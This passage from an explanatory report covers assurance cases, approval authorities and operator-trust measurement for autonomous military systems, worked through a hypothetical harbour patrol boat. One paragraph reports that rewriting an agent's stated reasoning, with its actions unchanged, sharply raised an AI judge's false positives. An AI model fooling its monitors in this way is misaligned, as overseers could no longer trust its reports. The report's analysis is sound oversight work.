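The monitor gets the other half of the allowance. If the navigation software proposes a dangerous command once every 10 hours, the monitor must fail on no more than one in 2,000, and it takes about 6,000 staged commands to show that it meets this limit. The 3,000 in the table would be enough only if the monitor had the whole allowance and the boat never failed to detect a dinghy.

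The staff could run the extra staged commands fairly cheaply. For the missed craft, they might do better to narrow their claim. If they sailed only after ten at night, when about one small craft a night comes close, 10,000 hours would include 1,250 close passes. The tolerable miss rate would then rise to 1 in 125, and 375 clean passes would be enough, fewer than the 540 they already have.

But only about 30 of those 540 passes took place after ten o'clock. The narrower claim therefore assumes that the detector works as well at midnight as in late twilight, and the staff must write that assumption into the case. The shore camera doesn't help much, because an unlit wooden dinghy may be invisible to both cameras. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for shared causes of failure like this one. Staged passes with an empty, unlit dinghy would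 test the assumption in a couple of weeks.

### Finding the doubts

Engineers call a specific reason to doubt a case a defeater. A kayaker's report of a near miss that appears in no log casts doubt on a claim. Salt on the shore camera's lens for four nights would cast doubt on the evidence. An unusually calm month leaves the evidence sound but not enough to support the claim, because 540 passes in flat water can't show what happens in a swell. The staff write each defeater beside the claim it affects, then answer it with evidence, change the boat or the patrol, or leave it open and name someone responsible for it.

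Nobody can be sure of having listed every defeater, but two reviewers who work separately can roughly estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the defeaters on the first one's list, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of the total, so there are about 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Some defeaters are harder to think of than others, and both reviewers will tend to miss those, so four is probably too low.

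In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025), Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the British company Synoptix offer a more systematic way to look for doubts about people and AI working together. They present the method as useful for an AI assistant in a command-and-control system, and their worked example is a fictional assistant that suggests landing orders to air traffic controllers. The method is a way to find the defeaters that an assurance case would have to answer, though they don't build a case themselves.

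Analysts first draw what the person and the machine each do, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each of these points they ask how the person might use the output in ways the designer didn't intend. They also ask six questions about the machine:

- How often is its output acceptable?
- Do its mistakes follow a pattern?
- Does it give the same answer to the same input?
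- Does a small change in the input change the answer a lot?
- How does it handle and report uncertainty?
- Does it get worse gradually near the edge of its design conditions?

Finally the analysts trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The example was inspired by a real event in December 2023, when an aircraft short of fuel missed a chance to land earlier because the controller had a complex and heavy workload. Larwood and colleagues list three things that could go wrong when the fictional assistant recommends a new landing order: the recommendation may keep changing, the controller may find it incomprehensible, or it may take too long to understand. They then trace the consequences and causes of an incomprehensible recommendation. A controller who meets the problem repeatedly may start ignoring the assistant, or may accept its advice without understanding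 it. The cause could be unusual data near the edge of the conditions the assistant was designed for.

They want engineers to do this analysis across the whole operational design domain. They suggest either warning the user when the system nears the edge of that domain, though they admit this could be hard to detect, or designing for somewhat wider conditions than anyone expects. They also say that how to check whether a design domain is right is an open research question. The harbour staff have the same difficulty, since they can measure visibility but have no way to measure whether tonight's small craft resemble last month's.

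The demonstration covers only one exchange in an invented system, and nobody has compared teams that use the method with teams that don't. Still, asking about patterns in mistakes takes very little effort, and it would have pointed the harbour staff towards low sun before 30 nights of patrols did.

For systems built on AI agents, Richard and colleagues group the doubts into four kinds: whether testers can specify what the system will do, whether it stays the same, whether the behavior of its parts predicts the behavior of the whole, and whether people can supervise it. The third is the least familiar. In one of their scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and each plan is valid by itself. But the plans may be based on different positions for the same forces, and testing each agent alone would not reveal that. Members of a planning staff used to catch such contradictions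 by talking to each other.

### How sure to be

Once the staff have answered what doubts they can, they will need to put a number on their remaining confidence. Suppose they are 95 per cent sure of each of the four sub-claims. The chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent, the sum of the four 5 per cent doubts, so they can claim only 80 per cent confidence that all four hold. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, they would need to be 98.75 per cent sure of each. That raises the 3 in the 3/T rule to about 4.4, and the number of clean passes required from 6,750 to roughly 9,900.

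This arithmetic is useful mainly as a warning. It works for claims based on counts, but nobody has counted how often a tired sailor forgets to load a keep-out zone, so any figure for that is a guess. It also leaves out claims the staff never thought to make, so if they overlooked the boat's wake, the percentages won't reflect it. A reader of the case probably learns more from a sentence such as "we assume that the detector works as well at midnight as at dusk, and our evidence is 30 passes" than from "confidence 80 per cent".

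### What defence agencies ask for

An armed patrol boat would need a longer assurance case. In April 2025 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice for developers and testers of autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It comes from the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which Mezzacappa and colleagues say exists to help the Department of Defense ensure that AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before troops receive them. Mezzacappa and colleagues also quote a 2022 Pentagon tenet on warfighter trust, which calls for training and a testing framework that combines real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and user feedback.

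The guidebook covers the operator as well as the weapon's reliability, so developers and testers who follow it need evidence about both. The harbour case would then need a fifth sub-claim, that the person who unlocks the gun trusts the targeting about as much as its reliability warrants. None of the evidence in the table is relevant to this sub-claim.

A confidence score on the operator's screen might help if it matches how often the software is right. When the software labels 1,000 contacts as hostile with 90 per cent confidence, about 900 of them should be hostile. If only 700 are, an operator who believes the score will trust the software too much, even if well trained. Testers can check the scores by counting the correct labels, and should do so separately for the harbour and the open sea.

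The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) covers more than autonomous weapons. A working group drawn mostly from defence ministries, companies and research institutes wrote it as "food for thought". It is not binding, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. The paper describes six phases of testing, from defining requirements through simulation and field trials to a final validation before deployment. It also lists 45 properties for judging the risks of AI in defence systems, including explainability, robustness and sovereignty, meaning control over one's own technology.

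A developer could score a patrol boat against all 45 items and still not know whether it may sail after sunset, since the list has no top claim. The list is more useful for finding defeaters. Sovereignty, for example, raises the question of whether a foreign supplier could withdraw the detector or tamper with its updates, which the harbour staff haven't considered.

The group's best argument concerns the operational design domain. An airliner's domain changes slowly, because regulators set flight paths and procedures and announce changes well in advance, but in war the enemy can change a fighter's domain on purpose. In the group's example, the enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight, and the fighter's model no longer recognises them. The air force wants a retrained model before the next mission, but repeating the full qualification would take too long. The group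 concludes that engineers and approval authorities have to invent a quicker procedure together, and it expects the balance to shift from assurance during development towards monitoring in use.

Elsewhere the group is oddly relaxed about deception. It calls painting tanks pink to fool an AI model a very remote concern while vehicles still struggle to drive themselves through natural terrain without satellite navigation. That order of work is reasonable for researchers, but a commander whose boat hunts smugglers can't put off dealing with deception.

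### Keeping the case current

Staff can handle an overnight update much more easily if they have an assurance case to check it against. In the harbour case, a new detector would invalidate the 540 passes that support the first sub-claim, while new navigation software would only require staff to count again how often it proposes dangerous commands.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends that engineers update AI safety cases continually, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a case should name the changes that require restrictions or a new check. For the boat, the staff might list a new software version, a late detection, the start of the fishing season, and 90 days without a review. The fishing season is on the list because it changes conditions in the harbour, even if the boat stays the same.

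An AI agent's memory can make evidence stale even without an update. In a scenario Richard and colleagues describe, software maintains a picture of the battlefield across changes of watch and passes to the next officer its own inferences mixed with real observations.

Once testers know how much such a system varies between identical runs, they can monitor the system in use for behaviour outside that range, but any departure still needs interpreting. Software that reorders a commander's priorities because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as software that has misunderstood the commander. Richard and colleagues propose that where evidence can't settle such questions, the assurance case should carry an expiry condition and a named owner, so that someone has to decide again whether to field the system.

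### The Nimrod safety case

People usually write an assurance case to get approval, so they may go looking for supporting evidence. A well-documented example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

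The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, which should have caught the fatal risk. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a conference talk by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, describes its history. The ministry outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturer. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, worked on it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40 per cent of the risks in it remained open or badly controlled, including the fatal one, and it did not address the missing fire suppression.

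The Nimrod safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the case already believed the aircraft was safe, so they had little reason to dwell on the fuel and the 400-degree pipe in the same bay. The harbour staff could easily make the same assumption after a month without a collision, but a boat that collides on average once every 100 nights would probably get through a month without one too.

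Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general were written to show that a machine was safe, not to find what might make it unsafe. They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. He had seen argument diagrams yards long, and warned of "false comfort in complexity". Lord Cullen had made similar criticisms of railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

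This is strong evidence that an assurance case can mislead people, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often, because reviewers investigate the cases behind disasters and rarely the ones that led somebody to fix a fault. The Nimrod's case was also written decades late, when the aircraft was already in service and admitting a design fault meant grounding a fleet in wartime. The harbour staff have less incentive to fool themselves, though they might have more if an admiral had promised 30 boats.

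### Can a case be kept honest?

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would explain how they manage risks instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and written in-house, with major input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a 2009 statement, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*).

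An independent reviewer has less reason to want the system approved, but also tends to know less about it. The people who know where the fuel collects are the ones who work on the aircraft. A reviewer who reads only what the developer supplies may end up checking only that the paperwork is in order. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that a case needs one person to build it and another with the skill to challenge it, and that the challenger is often missing. For the boat, a good challenger might be a local fishing skipper with no stake in the navy's schedule.

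AI may make this problem worse before it makes it better. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes AI agents that draft assurance cases, and *LLMs as Judges* explores using language models to review them. A thick document that once cost £400,000 could soon cost almost nothing, and a reviewing model might miss the same flaws as the drafting model. Presentation can also mislead judging models. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised a judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent.

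Requiring written counter-arguments makes it harder to leave a hazard out of an assurance case. The Nimrod case could describe the aircraft as safe without discussing the hot pipe. That would have been much harder if its writer had been required to complete the sentence "fuel could reach this pipe if..." The next question would have been what would put the fire out, and there was no answer. However, a team eager for approval can list easy doubts and rebut them. The navy could test for this the way a unit tests its operators, by planting a serious flaw in a practice case and seeing whether the reviewers find it.

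Evidence from operations is the hardest to arrange in advance, because it depends on the boat, the harbour and the weather. Operations had produced evidence about the Nimrod for decades, including fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard the leaks as normal. The harbour staff can guard against this by writing the thresholds for their risk indicators into the case now. For example, one late detection after sunset would suspend the patrols until the staff have explained it. The staff will find such rules easier to agree on before the boat has gone a year without incident.

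## Who approves fielding and accepts the remaining risk

An assurance case protects people only if someone who can refuse approval reads it. For an unarmed patrol boat, the last such person is the harbour commander, who can approve the patrol if the remaining risk is no higher than superiors allow. Earlier, while the navy is still buying the boat, US acquisition rules have the programme manager accept Low and Medium risks and an executive in charge of several programmes accept Serious ones. Only the service's top buying official can accept a High risk. If the navy armed the boat and let software choose the targets, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would also have to approve it.

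### Which weapons need senior approval

Those officials act under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It leaves out unarmed platforms, mines, cyber tools and any system that isn't a weapon. For the rest, the need for a senior review depends mainly on who picks the target and what the weapon is defending. On the patrol boat, the rules would work out roughly like this:

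| What the boat carries | Senior review |
|---|---|
| No weapon | None, because the directive does not apply |
| A gun that fires only at targets an operator has picked | None, though the directive's rules on testing and design apply |
| A gun that picks out and shoots down drones attacking the boat, while an operator can stop it | None, for the same reason |
| A gun that picks out smugglers' boats by itself | Before development and again before fielding |

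The self-defence exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect occupied bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, but only if the targets are equipment, not people. A Patriot battery probably qualifies.

To count as supervised, a weapon must let its operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which wasn't enough. A programme that claims the exemption should therefore time how long real operators take to stop an attack on a wrong target, as the harbour staff timed theirs with the dinghy. Exempt weapons still need realistic tests, but the three senior officials don't have to see the results.

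The service that wants a weapon also makes the first judgement about whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. It must write down its reasons, but the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons advises on such questions only when a service asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Perhaps nobody had built a weapon that needed it, or perhaps the exemptions were broad enough to cover every weapon. The statement doesn't cover reviews since then.

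### What the reviewers must see

The two reviews ask for different things, because the first one judges a design and the second a finished weapon.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
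| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations, with the real displays, training and tactics, show that they can |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Test results, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Safeguards | A design that keeps failures rare and limits their harm | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
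| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The weapon must also keep each attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off the attack or ask the operator. Before fielding, reviewers check that trained operators can understand the display, see what state the weapon is in, and switch its functions on and off.

None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. This is sensible, because a weapon that never fired would never hit the wrong target but couldn't do its job. But the directive doesn't define "acceptable", and leaves the under secretary for research to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Two reviewers could therefore read the same test report and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable,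 with nothing in the directive to settle it. The specific top claim of an assurance case would help them.

Approval also covers only what the reviewers saw. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Senior commanders must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. If reviewers had approved the gun only for daylight, the harbour commander could not make a dusk patrol acceptable by signing a risk worksheet. It can be hard to judge which changes are substantial. A different class of target clearly counts and a new map display clearly doesn't, but a retrained detector might or might not. Developers are the first to notice such a change, and they would rather not repeat the review.

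Putting a prototype into operational use counts as fielding, however the department bought it, but trying a weapon out in exercises or experiments does not. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that this version of the directive turned a vague process from 2012 into a procedure people could follow, without adding major new limits on what they could build.

### Waivers and the overdue update

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, which Human Rights Watch regards as a significant loophole. Congress has since narrowed it slightly. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Pentagon must now notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement does not let Congress block a waiver, and the weapon could be in use for a month before the committees hear of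 it.

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. By early December, the 2023 version was still the latest public one. An unpublished update is possible, since the Pentagon approved its April targeting doctrine without announcing it.

The memorandum gives only a general idea of what the update might contain. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to test AI rigorously and make sure it is reliable, robust and controllable. The department must now review the directive every year. Commanders stay accountable, but the passage on accountability is about privacy and civil liberties and doesn't settle who is responsible when a weapon picks the wrong target.

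A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a country after an accident there, which gives an enemy a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon whose testers had too little time to try such attacks themselves. The update hadn't been written yet, but the incentive he describes applies to any weapon that allies host.

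Congress might write the rules itself. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft that would put the existing review into law and require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. In the summer, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate language would get through the full Congress. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon but would make it extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Software that only recommends targets to an officer may not currently count as a weapon system, in which case no senior official has to review it.

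### Britain's responsible officers

Britain's Ministry of Defence gives this job to standing officers. Its AI directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI across defence, including unarmed systems such as a boat with a learned dinghy detector. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its projects follow the ministry's ethical principles. Teams must plan how they will monitor a system in service, and must reassess it when its software, data or use changes.

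The British officer remains responsible after the boat is delivered, which suits a machine that changes after delivery. The American officials review a weapon twice and need not review it again unless it changes substantially. However, the British officer belongs to the organisation that wants the boat and may oversee dozens of other projects. After the Nimrod disaster, British military aviation named "duty holders", senior officers who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. An AI officer who answers for a whole organisation's compliance is less directly connected to any particular accident than a duty holder is.

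A GAO survey from October 2026 shows the American weakness after fielding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that auditors asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about its guidelines. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage, but an official who doesn't know about monitoring probably has no named person to do it. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February.

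### Is delay a risk too?

Another month of tests leaves troops without the weapon for another month. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on approving defences against drones, and ExecutiveGov lists its main rules. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If another service has already cleared a system, a test result or a safety measure, officials must use that work to speed up their own decision. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials should give interim, conditional or time-limited approval before the paperwork is finished.

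Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. If an official hasn't responded to a request within 30 days, the person who made it must tell Hegseth's office. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. The task force's spokesperson said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

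The corrected counter-drone guidance of 5 November mostly changed how legal reviews are routed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the guidance has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The Department of War's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the rules on operational use stay the same and that nobody may compromise public safety.

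Some of this would improve approvals at any speed. Two services gain nothing by repeating a safety review for the same equipment in the same use, and a time-limited approval has an end date, which many permanent ones lack. A service may still repeat the review if a material change creates a new risk, but someone has to notice the change. An interceptor that passed its tests at a desert base might encounter fishing boats and gulls in a harbour, and an officer working to a 30-day deadline may not consider whether those differences are material.

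The memorandum also makes it easier for an official who isn't sure to approve than to refuse. Public accounts mention a signed explanation for each refusal but nothing similar for each approval.

Critics of the department's hurry point to cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 so that somebody independent of the buyers would judge whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and to end its contractor support. He called some of its work redundant, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes. The 2027 budget request would cut the office's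 funding by two-thirds, Liang reports, while the Senate draft would give it the extra job of checking autonomous weapons.

The armed services run most of the tests, so cutting the office doesn't cancel them, but it leaves fewer people to reject a weak test plan or an unchecked simulator, as the office did in 2025. Its reports for that year found about the usual share of tests adequate, but the year ended only four months after the cut, too soon to see much effect. The number of programmes it stops examining would better show the cut's effect.

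### What would settle the argument

An invented example shows when each side is right. Suppose an interceptor would prevent two-thirds of the injuries that drones cause at a base, but has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would injure an average of 0.6 friendly troops or bystanders a month. A month of testing would always find the fault.

| Drone attacks | Injuries a month with no interceptor | If the base fields it at once | If the base fields it only after it passes (from month two) |
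|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 3 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Light | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.014 |

Under heavy attack, even a faulty interceptor would reduce injuries from 3 to 1.6, so testing for the fault can't change the decision to field it. A commander should field the interceptor and look for the fault while using it. Under light attack, fielding it untested makes the base about four times as dangerous. In the middle row, waiting a month to test adds 0.08 injuries and then prevents 0.08 in every month that follows, so testing makes up for the delay by the end of the second month.

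The memorandum's reasoning therefore fits a base near a front line better than one in the United States. Vincent writes that recent drone incursions over American bases have raised fears of foreign surveillance, and many civilian aircraft fly in the skies there. But photographing a base may be preparation for an attack, so a commander can't be sure which row of the table applies.

To fill in a real table, the department would need two figures, neither of which is public. The first is how often late tests and reviews find a serious fault that earlier work missed. If they almost never do, Hegseth's side is right and the reviews mostly cause delay. The second is how many people were hurt while a system that would have protected them was waiting for approval.

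The most direct evidence would come from comparing the accident rates of weapons with interim approval and those with full approval. Suppose fully approved systems have one serious accident per 10,000 hours and interim ones have two. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, analysts would need about 54 accidents, or roughly 180,000 hours of use for each group. If near misses were 30 times as common as accidents, comparing those instead would take 6,000 hours for each group. The groups would also have to be alike. Officials should give interim approval to systems that look safe, so a low accident rate among them might only reflect good choices.

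The Senate draft includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which is close to what analysts would need. The counter-drone memorandum will produce a record of delays and refusals. Without a similar record of approvals that went wrong, the department would be measuring the risk of holding systems back but not the risk of fielding them.

### Commanders who monitor, and a command for machines

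The April 2026 targeting doctrine changes commanders' tasks more than their responsibilities. It envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. According to NDTV, commanders remain responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools their staff use. The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

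A commander who monitors a weapon instead of approving each strike has in effect accepted the risk of every strike in advance, as with the Octopus interceptor. That can be reasonable, but it requires evidence about the software's error rate in the area and hours the commander has set, and the commander gets that evidence from other people. The software's supplier has less say in how it is used. In January, Hegseth told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March it took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive argued that the technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Governments have good reasons not to let a company decide how they fight, but if the supplier can't refuse a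 use it thinks unsafe, the department needs its own people who can judge reliability.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could again change who accepts the remaining risk. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, and a memorandum of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department plans to choose a commander by 7 January. Congress may not pass the necessary law, since Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubts in the House. In that case, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead.

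The command is still a concept, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that most of the money and buying will stay with the armed services. The Senate's version of such a command would have its own authority over operational testing. A single four-star officer who develops, tests and supplies uncrewed systems would be much easier to hold responsible than several offices that each approved one piece. But that officer would also be judging the command's own products, which Congress created the test office to avoid.

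The project's leaders have promised that evidence will decide which systems survive. Their October letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, lists competitions, exercises and combat performance as that evidence. Combat is the most realistic test, but troops and bystanders suffer the consequences when a system fails. Relying on it moves some risk back into operations, though Colonel Helfrich said of the YFQ-42A that it is better to take risk in testing.

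### The name on the form

An operator has practical reasons to care who accepted the risk. If the boat turns late for a dinghy, the operator needs to know whom to tell and whether that person can stop the patrols. It is also hard to trust the people who approved a weapon without knowing who they are. A named commander with something to lose has presumably looked at the evidence, which is a better reason for trust than an office's stamp on a form.

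The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a serious objection to this way of thinking. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but a panel light told the operators only that the system had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame still went to them. Elish works from a few accident histories, so she explains how blame can shift but not how often it does.

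The patrol boat could easily produce such a case. With the sun low and a dinghy 60 metres ahead, the operator has 10 seconds to prevent a collision but needs 28. If the boat hits the dinghy, the log will show that a trained person was on watch and pressed stop too late. An investigator who reads only that entry will find human error. The staff can prevent this by writing on the worksheet, before the boat sails, that the operator can't prevent a collision in that light and that the commander accepts the risk anyway. The blame then goes to the commander, who could have kept the boat in port.

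But it may go no further than that, and the commander can become a crumple zone too. The commander relies on tests that other people ran and software that other people changed. Under the counter-drone rules, the commander might also have to explain a refusal in writing but not an approval. Signing for a risk means little unless the signer understood the evidence, had time to read it and could have refused without damaging their career. Otherwise, the worksheet should name the more senior person who set the deadline or cut the testing.

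## How operators' trust is measured and matched to the evidence

A commander who signs for the patrol boat also accepts the risk that its operator will trust it too much when the sun is low or stop it needlessly in open water. Almost all the evidence in the harbour staff's assurance case is about the boat, not its operator. Researchers can measure trust by asking people how much they trust a machine, counting what they do with it, or recording how their bodies react to it.

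### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed it for the US Air Force in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998). People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the ratings of the five negative statements and average all 12.

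Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings. If people with no opinion tend to score 4.6, for example, a crew average of 4.6 looks like mild trust but is little evidence of it. Comparing two crews that filled in the same form is safer, because the skew should affect both. Expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales add that the questionnaire's developers tested single words on people but built it from whole statements, which perhaps nobody tested.

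The questionnaire picks up large differences between systems. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), 270 people read about an AI system, such as a self-driving car, that performed either well or badly. Those who read about the better system reported more trust, by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. But the answers formed two clusters, one for trust and one for distrust, so a single average can mislead. An operator who gives the patrol boat 6 on every positive statement and 6 on every negative one averages 4.3 once the negative answers are reversed. A newcomer who answers 4 to everything scores almost the same, although the first operator may have learned when to be wary.

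In the same study, trust scores were the best predictor of whether people said they would follow the system. But none of the participants used a system, and people who have just ticked "I am confident in the system" may feel they ought to say they would follow it.

Razin and Alexander count more than 60 trust surveys. Some are better than others at showing why a person trusts a machine. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes the Trust of Automated Systems Test, which scores how well people think a system performs separately from how well they think they understand it. An operator who rates the boat's performance high and their own understanding low is a good candidate for more training. But all surveys miss whatever people don't know about their own trust, and most come at the end of a session, when an early loss of trust may no longer show.

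### Counting good and bad decisions

Takeovers and overrides are easy to count from a log, but they depend on workload and standing orders as well as trust. Researchers can also use eye tracking to measure how often and for how long an operator checks the boat. But watching doesn't guarantee that the operator will step in when needed, since the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the road.

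None of these counts shows whether the operator was right to rely on the machine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. The commonest approach needs a set of recommendations for which researchers know the right answers:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

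Suppose two operators each see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. Operator A accepts all 100. Operator B accepts 55 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 20/20 = 100 per cent | 5/20 = 25 per cent |
| Underreliance | 0/80 = 0 per cent | 25/80 = about 31 per cent |
| Right decisions | 80 | 70 |

Operator A makes more right decisions without exercising any judgement. Which operator is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with A, B avoids 15 wrong acceptances but makes 25 needless rejections, so B does less harm overall if a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless rejection. For suggested patrol routes, the two mistakes may be similarly harmful, and A may do better. If the software is recommending targets, a wrong acceptance could kill a fisherman, and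 B is clearly preferable.

Measuring these percentages precisely also takes more data than it might seem. B's 25 per cent is based on only 20 wrong recommendations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. Estimating it to within ten percentage points either way would take about 72 wrong recommendations. Software that errs once in 1,000 times would make that many errors in 72,000 recommendations on average, so researchers have to plant errors. If they plant too many, operators notice and start checking more carefully than they would on a real patrol, which makes overreliance look lower than it is.

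Operator B might also have reached many of the same answers alone. Raees and Papangelis describe newer measures that ask people to decide before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice.

Suppose B's first answer was right in 50 of the 80 cases where the recommendation was correct, and B switched to the advice in 5 of the other 30. Relative AI reliance is 5/30, or 17 per cent. In the 20 cases where the recommendation was wrong, suppose B was right at first in 16 and kept that answer in 15. Relative self-reliance is 15/16, or 94 per cent. B would have made 66 right decisions alone and made 70 with the advice. B is very hard to mislead but gains little from the software, which the first two formulas didn't show.

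Researchers disagree less about these formulas than about whether underreliance or overreliance is more common. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that, in a question-answering task, people missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to use good advice, and bad advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of cases. It also cites a systematic review that found underreliance more common across studies of people working with AI. The military debate, by contrast, focuses on overtrust.

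### Heartbeats and eye movements

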